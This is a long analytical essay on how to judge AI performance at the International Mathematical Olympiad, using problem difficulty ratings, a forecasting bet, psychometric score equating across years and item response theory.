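In his second Epoch AI article, Burnham nevertheless argued that the medals showed little about what new things AI could do. He relied on Evan Chen's MOHS ratings, which run from 0 to 60 in steps of 5, with few problems rated above 50. The table gives the 2025 ratings and summarizes Burnham's comments.

| Problem | Subject | MOHS rating | Burnham on the problem | Burnham on the AI solutions |
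|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | One insight is enough | Struggled with the geometry but got through with algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A long grind | Ground through it |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | The obvious approach works | Same approach as people |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Straightforward, with many cases | Same approach as people |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | The obvious approach works | Same approach as people |
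| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Needs creativity and abstraction | Wrong answer |

Such a paper is rare. In Chen's IMO ratings, which go back to 2000, only one other paper, from 2001, had at least five problems rated 25 or below. The only other problems rated 50 are Problem 6 from 2007 and Problem 6 from 2020.

AI systems had already solved problems harder than the five easier ones. In May 2025 Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved Problem 6 from 2024, which is rated 40. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, found that even Gemini 2.5 Pro, already publicly available, solved the 2025 Problem 3 in at least one of four attempts. Burnham concluded that solving five problems rated 25 or lower was only incremental progress. Failing the problem rated 50 ruled out only extremely rapid progress, and the exam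 had no problems rated between 25 and 50.

He also read the proofs, because a rating doesn't show how a system reached its answer. Problem 3 concerns functions f from the positive integers to the positive integers such that f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for all a and b. Contestants had to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such f and every n.

Since the condition holds for every a and b, the natural first step is to set both equal to n, which shows that f(n) divides n^n − f(n)^f(n). Since f(n) also divides f(n)^f(n), it must divide n^n. Substituting primes then shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p.

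In the second case, suppose some odd prime r divided f(n). Setting a = n and b = r shows that f(n) divides r^n − 1, so r would divide r^n − 1, which is impossible because r divides r^n. Every f(n) is therefore a power of 2. The rest of the proof limits how large that power can be and finds an example that reaches the limit, which gives c = 4. Both AI systems followed this route with small variations.

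Problem 6 has no such easy start. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 by 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. Far fewer tiles are enough than the naive guess of 4048, and no LLM found the right number. Burnham would have learned more from a somewhat easier problem of the same kind.

Burnham did credit the systems with reliability. Each could submit only one solution per problem, and both solved five problems without a logical gap. No program can check a proof in ordinary language, so this was evidence that a model could meet a demanding human standard of correctness. He thought the same ability could be useful well beyond mathematics, wherever experts can recognise a good answer but software cannot verify it.

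### How Chen rates a problem

Burnham's argument relies on one person's ratings, as he acknowledged. He called the ratings subjective, but as close to an authoritative expert opinion as anyone could get.

The full guide, Chen's *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025), defines most of the ratings by how students at the IMO should do on a problem. A 5 is the easiest problem that belongs in the contest. Students from the top ten countries should solve a 15 comfortably, even when it appears as Problem 2 or 5, and 25 is the lowest rating at which they might have trouble. A 35 is the hardest problem that should appear as Problem 2 or 5. No country should get full marks on a 40. Chen calls a 50 "brutal" and expects fewer than about five students to solve it. He considers anything higher unsuitable for a timed exam.

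Difficulty also depends on what a student already knows. Chen rates problems for well-trained students and lists the standard theorems he assumes at each level. Projective geometry, for example, belongs to level 15, so a problem that is very easy with it but has no simple solution without it gets a 15. He assumes that students have never seen more specialised results, even if one of them would make a problem trivial.

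That assumption is less safe for an LLM, which may have read the relevant research. In Burnham's example, models recognised that Problem 3 of the 2025 USAMO was related to Gabriel graphs, a topic he doubted the organisers expected any student to know. Recognising this wasn't enough for them to solve the problem, but similar knowledge might be enough on another.

Chen also counts the work of writing a complete and correct solution in his ratings. Problem 4 of 2012 needs no deep idea, but he gives it a 15 because its many cases are slow to work through and easy to get wrong. He first thought Problem 1 of 2017 too easy for the IMO, then made several mistakes while writing it up and settled on a 5. A high rating can reflect tedious work as well as insight, so the rating alone is not enough for someone looking for creativity, as Burnham was.

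Chen has never presented the scale as precise. He ends his guide's explanation of the ratings by calling them "a whole lot of nonsense". He held the scale back for a few months before launching it in *mohs hardness scale* (2019) because he worried that it might do more harm than good. Students might take less pride in solving their first olympiad problem if he had rated it 0.

Chen went further in *MOHS was a mistake* (2024). He wrote that students were arguing endlessly over whether a problem deserved a 10 or a 30, partly because missing an "easy" problem threatened their view of themselves as strong problem-solvers. They were also bad at predicting results. Some confidently stated that 75% of contestants had solved a problem, and the statistics a week later showed that they were badly wrong. Chen now advises students to stop using the scale once they no longer need help choosing practice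 problems.

The post is mostly about how the ratings affect students, and Chen suspects that difficulty would be much easier to judge if egos were not involved. The post is weak evidence that his own ratings are wrong. It is better evidence against casual judgements of difficulty, especially by people who have not tried the problem or who care how the argument turns out, and many people who comment on AI results fit both descriptions.

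### Average scores as an alternative

The IMO publishes every contestant's mark on every problem, so anyone can measure a problem's difficulty by its average mark out of 7 instead of relying on an expert's judgement. Chen himself uses these statistics, which help correct for the way a problem starts to look easy to someone who has thought about it for weeks.

He raised one of his ratings because of them. He had solved Problem 1 of 2005 immediately, but many top countries had students who failed on it. Students normally attempt the first problem, so he could see no explanation except that it was harder than it looked, and he gave it a 20.

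Averages can also mislead, because students must divide their time between the day's three problems. If Problem 2 takes too long, marks on Problem 3 fall as well. Some students skip a problem because of its position. Generous partial credit or a stronger field raises the average.

Two problems from the same day in 2017 show how large these effects can be. Problem 2 had an average score of 2.304 and Problem 3 an average of 0.042, or about 26 points in total among 615 contestants. Problem 3 looks much harder by that measure, but Chen rates both problems 40.

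In his view, the marking scheme for Problem 2 was far too generous. Students could earn the first point just by stating some of the functions that satisfied the equation, and many got 4 or 5 points without coming close to a solution. Even in top teams, only about two of the six students typically solved it. The problem also took a lot of time, because students could keep trying substitutions that led nowhere.

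Few of them then had time for Problem 3, a pursuit game in which a hunter tries to stay close to an invisible rabbit. The problem looked frightening and offered almost no partial credit. Chen solved it without paper in a shopping mall, and many of his students solved it when he gave it to them on its own. Some team leaders had voted to use it as Problem 5. He admits that this evidence is anecdotal, but an average of 0.042 plainly reflects more than the difficulty of the mathematics. This matters for AI comparisons because a system that works on each problem separately does not lose time for Problem 3 by getting stuck on Problem 2.

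Averages are even harder to compare over decades. Chen's six difficulty ratings for 2001 add up to 105, the lowest total since 2000, compared with 130 for 2025. Yet contestants averaged 30.5% of the available points in 2001 and 43.77% in 2025, according to the IMO. Either Chen underrates the difficulty of old problems, or students have become better prepared for them. He rates problems by their difficulty for well-trained students and published the scale 18 years after the 2001 contest, so better preparation probably explains at least part of the gap.

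### The 2025 ratings against the marks

The official marks support the main part of Burnham's account. A blog post quoted in an online discussion, *Maxproof* (ilreb, 2026), compared the average marks on every Problem 3 and Problem 6 since 2000. The 2025 Problem 3 was by far the easiest, and the 2025 Problem 6 was the fourth hardest. Chen rated the 2025 Problem 3 at 25, the same as four other problems in those positions, so if anything the students' marks make it look easier than his rating does.

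The agreement is looser on Problem 6 from 2025. It had six full solutions and 55 partial ones, so its average was at least 0.15. The 2017 rabbit problem had a much lower average but is rated 40, ten below Problem 6.

Among the easier problems, the ratings are a poor guide to how ordinary contestants did. Chen rates Problem 5 at 15, which his scale calls "somewhat easy". That is the same as Problem 4 and slightly below Problem 2. But according to the IMO site, the team that came 38th scored 40 out of 42 on Problem 4, 33 on Problem 2 and only 12 on Problem 5, almost as low as its 11 on Problem 3. Six students from one country cannot settle the order of difficulty, and Chen's definition of a 15 refers to the top ten countries.

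The size of the gap between two ratings is also uncertain. A broader Epoch AI scale, which combines Chen's MOHS ratings with ratings from the website Art of Problem Solving, puts three of the 2025 problems at 7, two at 8 and one at 9. The gap between the second-hardest problem and the hardest is 25 points on MOHS, half of that scale's usual range, but only one point on Epoch AI's scale. Both scales rate Problem 6 as the hardest, but neither measures how much more ability it takes to solve.

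### Explaining a success away

One weakness of reading results problem by problem is that a critic may always find a reason why the solved problems were easy, so that no result ever counts as progress. Burnham's two articles show this risk. Before the contest, he wrote that an LLM solving Problem 3 or 6 would be, at a minimum, a leap forward in proof-writing. After an LLM solved Problem 3, he described the result as incremental.

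The reason was a good one in this case, because Burnham's forecast used a problem's position as a stand-in for its difficulty, and the jury had misplaced Problem 3. Chen's account of the contest shows that while preparing to mark the problem, before reading any student's solution, he also concluded that it was misplaced, and he was not trying to play down an AI result.

The exact rating of 25 is less independent. Chen's guide of 4 June 2025 stops at the 2024 contest, and Burnham had quoted the 2025 ratings by 7 August. Chen must have chosen the ratings around the time of the contest or in the weeks after, when he probably knew how students had done and may have known which problems AI had solved.

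Another rater's experience suggests how much such knowledge can matter. According to *FAQs for Subjective Ratings (MOHs)*, on the Art of Problem Solving site, this rater publishes ratings only for problems he or she has solved. Those ratings average 4.5 points below Chen's, while the ratings for problems the rater could not solve averaged 6.7 points above Chen's. The 11-point difference is more than two steps on the scale, enough to turn a "medium" problem into a "tough" one, though part of it must come from selection, since people tend to solve the problems that suit them. Someone who already knows that an AI has solved a problem could easily underrate it in the same way.

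Reading the proofs leaves even more room for judgement. Burnham discounted the solutions to Problems 3, 4 and 5 because they followed the straightforward human route. He had also written that if AlphaProof found a solution missing from the organisers' guide, it would probably be uninteresting. A proof could therefore fail to impress him whether or not it resembled the human solutions.

Burnham named Problem 5 of 2024, rated 35, as an example of a problem that needs creativity. In it, a snail has to cross a grid full of hidden monsters in as few attempts as possible. AlphaProof failed on it, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high failed all 100 times Burnham tried it. A solution to a new problem of that kind would have counted as progress by his standard and changed his mind, even if people disagreed about which new problems were similar enough.

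### A bet on the hardest problem

The best protection against explaining results away is to write down beforehand which result would count. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, did this more than three years before the 2025 contest. Christiano (2022) recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025, within the students' time limits. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. They staked reputation instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, because he had thought it twice as likely and log₂(16/8) = 1. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit.

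Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. Yudkowsky gave no figure for this, so it was not part of the bet. To avoid arguing later about which problem was hardest, Christiano defined it in advance as Problem 6, with two exceptions. It would be Problem 3 if Problem 6 was geometry, or if Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics. He wanted to leave out geometry because he expected it to be easy for machines.

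Applying the rule to the four contests, with Chen's ratings in brackets, gives these choices:

| Year | Problem 3 | Problem 6 | "Hardest" under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Number theory (40) | Combinatorics (40) | Problem 6 |
| 2023 | Algebra (30) | Geometry (45) | Problem 3 |
| 2024 | Combinatorics (45) | Algebra (40) | Problem 3 |
| 2025 | Number theory (25) | Combinatorics (50) | Problem 6 |

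The rule was useful in 2024. AlphaProof solved Problem 6, which fewer students had solved than any other problem that year, so its supporters could have said that it had beaten the hardest problem. Having a rule written in advance prevents such special pleading, and this one identified Problem 3 as the hardest, which AlphaProof failed to solve. But such a rule can still give a poor result, as it did in 2023, when it selected a problem rated only 30, five points below that year's Problem 5.

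Christiano acknowledged this in the discussion below his post, where he called the hardest-problem test "noisy in its own way" and suggested instead asking someone who has not seen the AI's results which problem looks hardest for a machine. That would keep the expert's judgement but remove the temptation to adjust it after seeing the results.

On the page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, Christiano set out how he would judge whether an AI had earned gold. The AI had to earn enough points for gold from complete solutions, with no partial credit. It had 4.5 hours for each day's problems and could submit only one final proof per problem. Its makers had to finalize the system before seeing the problems, and could not run it a hundred times and report the best attempt. He was willing to accept a company's own marking if it looked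 defensible.

After the 2025 results, Christiano confirmed that an AI had won gold, and the market paid out to those who had bet on it. But neither Google's nor OpenAI's system had solved Problem 6, so the forecast about the hardest problem held. Christiano had written in 2022 that an AI winning gold without solving the hardest problems would change his views in the same direction as a full success, but by less.

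Burnham therefore did not invent his distinction after the contest to belittle it. One commenter on the 2022 post, a former IMO silver medallist who had served on the jury of another difficult olympiad, had already written that on a paper like the one from 2015, a specialised AI could solve the five easiest problems and score 35 without being remotely able to solve the sixth. The 2025 systems were general-purpose models, but they also scored 35 by solving the five easiest problems and not the sixth.

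### The 2026 problems

The perfect scores of 2026 leave less to argue about, since RedNote's and Huawei's systems solved every problem. It is still unclear how hard the hardest problems were. Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026) covers the proofs but not difficulty ratings, so the best evidence comes from students' marks.

The table shows the points, out of 42, that three teams earned on each problem. The figures for the US team and the team that came 57th are from the IMO site.

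| Team | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 | Problem 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2nd) | 42 | 28 | 27 | 42 | 38 | 30 |
| United Kingdom (equal 8th) | 42 | 19 | 8 | 42 | 41 | 11 |
| Team in 57th place | 39 | 6 | 2 | 31 | 14 | 2 |

Problems 2, 3 and 6 of 2026 were hard for all three teams. But two members of the US team alone got full marks on the paper, so none of these problems seems to have been as hard as Problem 6 of 2025, which only six students in the whole contest solved.

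Problem 3 has the kind of pitfall that Chen's scale counts towards difficulty. Two players take turns marking cuts on a stick, up to n each, and then take turns claiming the pieces. Contestants had to find how much of the stick the first player can guarantee getting. According to Chen, many proposed strategies for the second player repeatedly cut one of the two longest pieces. He gives a stick with five cuts on which every version of this strategy fails. A solver that relied on it would have lost marks, so a full score on this problem is better evidence of careful reasoning than a full score on the 2025 Problem 3.

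## The view that years must be put on one scale

Organisations that run large examinations faced the problem of papers that differ in difficulty long before AI companies did. They collect data on how the papers compare in difficulty, convert the scores to a common scale, and compare only the converted scores. By that standard, the 28 points of 2024 and the 35 points of 2025 are in different units, and the difference between them means very little.

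Test-makers long ago gave up on avoiding the problem by writing equally hard tests. Levine (1955), in *Equating the Score Scales of Alternate Forms*, considered the methods of writing tests too imprecise for this and concluded that testers had to run an experiment to find the right adjustment. Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, points out that without such an experiment, a higher average could come from an easier version of the test, better students or both.

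Kolen also explains why testers don't grade each group against itself, as the IMO does with its medals. Suppose a test takes place in February and August, and the examiners convert the scores so that each group averages 50. If the August group is stronger, a candidate who knows this can get a higher score by taking the test in February. The second problem, which the IMO's medals share, is that the examiners can't see a trend, because the average is always 50.

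### What equating demands

Equating is meant to make scores from two forms interchangeable, which is a lot to ask. The *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to a statistical program, gives these conditions, following a 2006 chapter by Paul Holland and Neil Dorans:

- Both forms must measure the same construct, meaning the same ability or mix of abilities.
- They must measure it with equal reliability, so that luck plays no larger part in one score than in the other.
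- The conversion must be symmetric. If 28 on one paper becomes 34 on the other, then 34 must become 28 on the way back. Ordinary regression fails this test, because it pulls predictions towards the average in both directions.
- The result must be equitable, so that test takers have no reason to prefer either form.
- The conversion must be the same for every group of test takers, a property known as population invariance.

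Strict equity is almost impossible to achieve. The psychometrician Frederic Lord argued in 1980 that test forms that are not perfectly reliable can satisfy it only if they are already interchangeable, and so do not need equating. In practice, testers try to come close.

Olympiad papers do not easily meet several of these conditions. Each problem carries a sixth of the marks, so replacing a geometry problem with a combinatorics problem changes what the paper measures. Google's 2024 systems solved neither of that year's combinatorics problems and would probably have done better on a paper without them, even one that students found just as hard. Kolen is firm that equating corrects for differences in difficulty but not in content.

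Reliability is also modest with only six problems. A common estimate, Cronbach's alpha, compares the variances of the marks on each problem with the variance of the total (variance is the square of the standard deviation):

α = [k/(k − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the problem variances)/(variance of the total)]

Here k is the number of problems. In Myers's statistics for the 2005 IMO, the six problem variances add up to 46.5 and the variance of the total is 139.9, so alpha is 0.80. Large admissions tests usually have an alpha above 0.9. The standard deviation of the total scores is 11.8 points, so an alpha of 0.80 implies a typical error of about 5.3 points in a contestant's total, or three-quarters of the marks for one problem. A different set of six problems, equally hard on average, could easily have moved a student across a medal boundary.

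Population invariance matters most for AI because the data for any conversion come from students. In Li and colleagues' physics olympiad results, the models' scores fell by more than the human gold cut-off did, which suggests that a conversion that is accurate for students can be inaccurate for AI models.

### Collecting the data

Testers need something that stayed the same between two test forms to separate the forms' difficulty from the strength of the people who took them. Kolen describes three designs, which differ in what stays the same.

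In a single-group design, the same people take both forms. If they average 72 on Form 1 and 77 on Form 2, then Form 2 is about five points easier. People may tire during the second test or benefit from practice on the first, so half of them take the forms in the opposite order. The drawback is that everyone has to take two tests.

In a random-groups design, each person takes only one form. The examiners hand out the two forms alternately, so each person gets one by chance. With enough people, the two groups will be about equally strong, so a difference between their averages must come from the forms. This design needs more people than the single-group design, and both forms have to be ready on the same day.

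Many examinations can use only one form per date, for security or practical reasons. They rely on an anchor, a set of items that appears in both forms. In Kolen's example, two forms of 100 questions have 20 questions in common. Group A averages 72 on Form 1, and Group B averages 77 on Form 2. On the common questions, Group A answers 65% correctly and Group B answers 75%. If the forms were equally difficult, Group B should lead by about ten points overall, but it leads by only five. Form 2 is therefore probably harder, even though its average score is higher. Kolen calls this reasoning a considerable oversimplification and says that a proper equating method might even reverse the conclusion.

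The anchor has to be a miniature version of the whole test. Kolen imagines a test with equal numbers of two types of question. Group A gets 70% of Type I and 80% of Type II right, while Group B gets 80% and 70%, so both average 75%. If three-quarters of the anchor questions are Type I, Group A will score 72.5% on the anchor and Group B 77.5%. The examiners would wrongly conclude that Group B was stronger and adjust the scores accordingly. Kolen recommends using long anchors, putting each common question in roughly the same position on both forms, and linking a new form to two earlier ones through separate anchors as a check.

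Some testing programmes measure how hard new items are before the items count towards scores, so they know a new form's difficulty before using it. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) includes item pre-equating in its list of designs. In this design, test takers answer new items alongside an existing form.

### Three ways to convert a score

Once the data are in, the examiners have to decide what makes a score x on form X equivalent to a score y on form Y. Mean equating assumes that one form is harder than the other by the same number of points at every level:

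y = x + mean(Y) − mean(X)

Linear equating also allows for a difference in spread. It treats two scores as equivalent if they are the same number of standard deviations from their averages:

y = mean(Y) + [sd(Y)/sd(X)] (x − mean(X))

The 2005 and 2017 IMO papers show how much the spread of scores can matter. Their averages were close, at 13.9 and 14.6 points, but the standard deviation was 11.8 in 2005 and only 6.9 in 2017. Mean equating turns the 2005 gold cut-off of 35 into 35.7, a score that nobody reached in 2017. Linear equating gives 14.58 + (6.885/11.826)(35 − 13.85), or about 26.9. The 2017 gold cut-off was 25. The strength of the field may have changed over the twelve years, but no plausible change would make 35.7 a reasonable equivalent of the 2005 cut-off.

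Equipercentile equating, which the medal view already relies on informally, drops the assumption of a straight line. If F(x) is the percentile of a score x on form X, and G(y) is the percentile of a score y on form Y, the equivalent score is the one that satisfies:

G(y) = F(x)

This method works even when test forms differ a lot in difficulty for strong test takers and hardly at all for weak ones. It needs a lot of data because it depends on how many people scored near each point on the scale.

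### Converting 2024 scores to 2025

The official IMO results are enough to apply two of these methods to the contests where AI first made headlines. According to the IMO, contestants averaged 38.2% of the 42 points in 2024 and 43.77% in 2025, or 16.04 and 18.38 points. Mean equating adds the difference, 2.34 points, to any 2024 score, so Google's 28 becomes 30.3.

The equipercentile conversion finds the 2025 score with the same share of contestants ahead of it as a score of 28 had in 2024. The IMO's 2024 ranks show 58 contestants above 28 points and 17 on exactly 28. Counting half of those 17 as above puts 66.5 of 609 contestants, or 10.9%, ahead of a score of 28. The same share of the 2025 field of 630 is 68.8 contestants. The IMO's 2025 ranks show 26 contestants above 35 and 46 on exactly 35, so the matching position is near the bottom of the group on 35. By the usual convention, a score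 of 35 covers the interval from 34.5 to 35.5, with the 46 contestants spread evenly across it. The equivalent score is then 35.5 − (68.8 − 26)/46, or 34.6.

The table applies both methods to that score and to the 2024 medal cut-offs.

| Score in 2024 | Significance in 2024 | 2025 equivalent by mean equating | 2025 equivalent by equipercentile equating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Bronze cut-off | 18.3 | 18.8 |
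| 22 | Silver cut-off | 24.3 | 27.7 |
| 28 | Google's AI systems | 30.3 | 34.6 |
| 29 | Gold cut-off | 31.3 | 34.9 |

The methods nearly agree for a contestant in the middle of the field but differ by more than four points for Google's score. The 2025 paper was much easier for strong students, who could solve five of the six problems, but not for weak ones. Contestants near the silver and gold boundaries gained about six points. Since the average gain across the field was only 2.3, the weaker half must have gained very little. Mean equating adds only this average gain to a high score, which is too little. It also turns a perfect 42 into 44.3, which is impossible.

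Linear equating would not fix this. To convert 28 to 34.6, the 2025 scores would need a standard deviation about 1.35 times that of 2024, and the same formula would then convert 42 to more than 53. A maximum score compresses the best contestants' scores near the top, and a linear conversion cannot account for that. Of the methods tried here, the equipercentile conversion is clearly the most believable for a score as high as an AI's.

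The choice of equating method makes a large difference to how much AI appears to have improved. The 35 points that Google's and OpenAI's systems scored in 2025 are equivalent to 32.7 points on the 2024 paper by mean equating and 29.4 by equipercentile equating. The improvement over Google's 2024 systems is therefore 7 points in raw scores, 4.7 by mean equating and 1.4 by equipercentile equating.

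A converted score of 34.6 describes the standing of Google DeepMind's 2024 systems among the students, not their chances on any particular problem. None of these figures predicts what the 2024 systems would have scored on the 2025 paper. Google DeepMind's 28 points came from four complete solutions, so its systems would most likely have scored another multiple of seven.

Both conversions also assume that the 2024 and 2025 contestants are random samples from one population, as in the random-groups design. This assumption cannot be tested with the IMO's data, and nobody assigned students to years at random. If the 2025 students would have beaten the 2024 students by one point on the same paper, only 1.3 points of the difference between the averages would be due to the difficulty of the papers, and mean equating would turn 28 into 29.3.

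This is the same assumption that people make when they compare medals or percentiles from different years. Without an anchor, equipercentile equating adds little to ranks. For example, it converts the 2024 bronze, silver and gold cut-offs to 18.8, 27.7 and 34.9, close to the jury's actual 2025 cut-offs of 19, 28 and 35. The results were almost bound to be similar because both procedures follow the ranks. Anyone who wants a common scale because ranks are not good enough needs a link between the years that does not come from the ranks.

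### How large examinations hold a standard

Established exams build that link in advance. The bar exam's multiple-choice section repeats some questions from earlier sittings. The SAT, a test for admission to American universities, long had an unscored section, which students could not identify, for trying out new questions and for equating. The digital SAT still mixes a few unscored questions into every part of the test. Students cannot tell which questions count, so they have a reason to try equally hard on all of them.

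England's school examinations are a closer parallel to an olympiad. Pupils take GCSEs at about 16. The papers are new each summer and later pupils use them for practice, so the exam boards cannot reuse questions as an anchor between years. They instead use information about the pupils, under an approach called comparable outcomes, which holds that a year group similar to the previous one should get similar grades.

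To apply it, the boards look at how the year group did in national tests at the end of primary school, about five years earlier. They use the relationship between those tests and GCSE grades in a reference year to predict what share of the new group should reach each grade. They then choose the grade boundaries, the equivalent of the IMO's cut-offs, so that results are close to the prediction. Senior examiners also read pupils' work at the boundaries and can argue for a change. If a paper is harder than intended, marks fall and the boundaries fall with them, so the share of pupils with each grade barely changes.

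England's method goes further than the IMO's rule, which gives medals to the same proportion of contestants however strong they are. If a year group has better primary-school results, more of its pupils get high grades. But the method assumes that pupils make the same progress between 11 and 16 as earlier pupils did. If secondary schools improved, the prediction based on primary-school results would not rise, and the exam boards would tend to mistake the better marks for an easier paper.

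The National Reference Test, which started in 2017, tracks changes in pupils' performance from year to year. Each year, a sample of pupils from more than 300 schools takes it in English or mathematics a few months before their GCSEs. Most questions stay the same, and the organisers keep them secret. A pupil's score does not count towards their own grades. Ofqual, the exams regulator, can use a change in the overall results as evidence that the year group has improved or declined, and let GCSE grades reflect it.

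The pandemic showed that linking years through pupils' earlier results can be fragile. England cancelled its primary-school tests in 2020 and 2021, so there were no primary-school results from which to predict the GCSE grades of the pupils who reached that stage in 2025 and 2026. An examination with a reference test and experienced examiners can manage without such results, but the IMO has no reference test, and its jury sets medals without any estimate of how strong the field is.

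### The 1986 reading anomaly

Repeating questions is not enough if the conditions around them change, as the 1986 reading test of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) showed. NAEP tests samples of American pupils to follow national trends.

NAEP compared the reading performance of pupils aged 9, 13 and 17 with that of pupils of the same ages in 1984. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports a substantial fall at ages 9 and 17 and a slight improvement at 13. It was hard to think of anything in American schools that could have lowered the scores of the youngest and oldest groups in two years without lowering those of the middle group. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that the results were apparently the first of their kind in the assessment's 18-year history, and that investigating them delayed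 publication by at least four months. Archie Lapointe, NAEP's executive director, said they posed "a real mystery."

A panel of experts blamed changes in the design and administration of the test. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that most members thought these changes might have hurt poorer students in particular and lowered the averages. Jeanne Chall, a professor of education at Harvard, argued that the declines were real. Her objection was reasonable at the time. The panel's explanation was plausible, but the test and the pupils had changed together, so data from 1984 and 1986 alone could not show how much of the fall was due to the test.

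NAEP therefore ran an experiment. In 1988 it gave some pupils the 1984 version of the reading test and others the 1986 version, so that the two could be compared within one year. Education Week (1990) reported that, after allowing for the changes in the test, average reading proficiency had fallen only slightly between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages, and was back at its 1984 level by 1988. On NAEP's scale of 0 to 500, the published averages went from 211 in 1984 to 212 in 1988 at age 9, stayed at 257 at age 13, and went from 289 to 290 at age 17.

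The probable cause was that NAEP reused the 1984 questions in 1986 with the same wording but in different surroundings and under different time pressure. The investigators admitted that they did not fully understand the results, and NAEP again decided not to report the 1986 figures. The large decline was an artefact, but a small real decline remains possible, so Chall may have been partly right.

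In NAEP's statistical models, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the pupil's ability and the item's properties, wherever the item appears. NAEP's *Context Effects* acknowledges that position, neighbouring items and timing always have some influence. They usually do little harm to an estimate of how well pupils read in one year, but they matter much more when detecting a small change between years, because the error can be larger than the change. The remedy is to present the items that measure change in identical conditions each time. The 1990 report also recommended that NAEP use new items for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

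AI results are subject to the same kind of error. Martínez changed GPT-4's score on identical bar exam questions just by changing the prompt, and Google's systems worked under very different conditions in 2024 and 2025. Even if both years' competitions had used the same six problems, Google's two scores would not have been measured in the same way.

### What an olympiad can and cannot offer

IMO problems are supposed to be new, so the contest cannot repeat old ones as an anchor for comparing years. Repeating a problem would not help much with AI anyway, because models may have seen it in training. The jury also does not try the problems out on a large group of comparable students before the contest, as the SAT's makers do with new questions, and a leak from such a trial could ruin the paper. The jury therefore has to guess how hard each problem will be, and errors like the misplacement of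 Problem 3 in 2025 are to be expected.

Even if the IMO changed its rules, its papers would be too short to share a representative set of problems between years. In Kolen's example, a fifth of the questions were common to both forms. A fifth of an IMO paper is roughly one problem, which cannot represent a contest that covers algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. If the shared problem were geometry, a year with many contestants well trained in geometry would look like a strong year, and all the other problems would look harder than they were. The problem's position on the paper would also affect its marks, as it did with the rabbit problem of 2017.

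The other two designs are also unavailable. All contestants sit the same paper on the same day, so the organisers cannot randomly assign each contestant one of two papers. Students who return the following year do take both papers, but with a year of training in between. A fixed AI model could sit both, but this would only measure how difficult the papers are for that model.

The remaining option is linking, the general term for relating scores on tests that are not close enough to equate. The *equate Package Vignette* describes linked scales as similar but not interchangeable. American universities use this kind of link to compare applicants who took the SAT with those who took the ACT. The published table pairs scores that are about equally rare, but this does not mean that a student would get the paired score on the other test.

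The conversion from 2024 to 2025 is defensible if it claims only that a score of 28 in 2024 was about as rare among IMO contestants as a score of 34 or 35 in 2025. It needs a margin of error because each year's contestants are a limited group, and one group may have been a little stronger than the other. If the true share of 2025 contestants above the matching score was between 9% and 13%, rather than exactly 10.9%, the equivalent of 28 is between about 33 and 35. Even 33 is well above the 30.3 that mean equating gives. Relative to the students, the 2025 AI systems therefore gained between zero and two points on the 2024 systems, measured on the 2025 exam.

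Longer comparisons need a chain of such links. Kolen shows how a testing programme converts scores on a third form to the second and then to the first, which works well when each link is sound. At the IMO, each link would assume that the contestants in two consecutive years were equally strong, and gradual improvement among the students, too small to notice in one year, would accumulate along the chain. The chain also cannot properly measure the AI systems of 2026, because they scored the maximum.

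## Item response theory and what one paper can show

Equating uses total scores, whereas item response theory (IRT) uses results on individual problems to estimate each problem's difficulty and each test taker's ability together. IRT therefore seems useful both for comparing results problem by problem and for putting them on a common scale, though a paper of six problems provides very little information for these estimates, and IRT cannot connect two years by itself.

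### The models

The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. Each test taker has an ability, θ, and each item has a difficulty, b. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

A solver whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% if ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. It falls to 27%, 12% and 5% at one, two and three units below. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7.

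The Rasch model assumes that every item separates strong solvers from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, for each item:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When the discrimination a is 2, a solver one unit above a problem's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, compared with 73% when a is 1. A problem with a long list of cases, where good students often make mistakes, would probably have a low discrimination. Multiple-choice tests often need a third parameter for lucky guesses, but proof problems don't, because solvers can't produce a proof by guessing.

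Both formulas treat a problem as either solved or unsolved, while IMO marks run from 0 to 7. *SMART* (2025), a study that predicts the difficulty of short-answer questions, handles marks of this kind with the generalized partial credit model. For an olympiad problem, the model has seven steps, from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on. Each step has its own difficulty, which is the ability at which the two neighbouring marks are equally likely. The chance of getting exactly m marks is proportional to

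e^(a[(θ − b₁) + (θ − b₂) + … + (θ − bₘ)])

and a mark of 0 has the value 1. Dividing each of the eight values by their sum gives the probabilities.

If markers gave only 0 or 7, this would reduce to the two-parameter model, with the average of the seven steps as the difficulty and 7a as the discrimination. Real olympiad marks can come close to this, as on the problem Chen marked in 2024, so treating a problem as solved or unsolved is a tolerable simplification.

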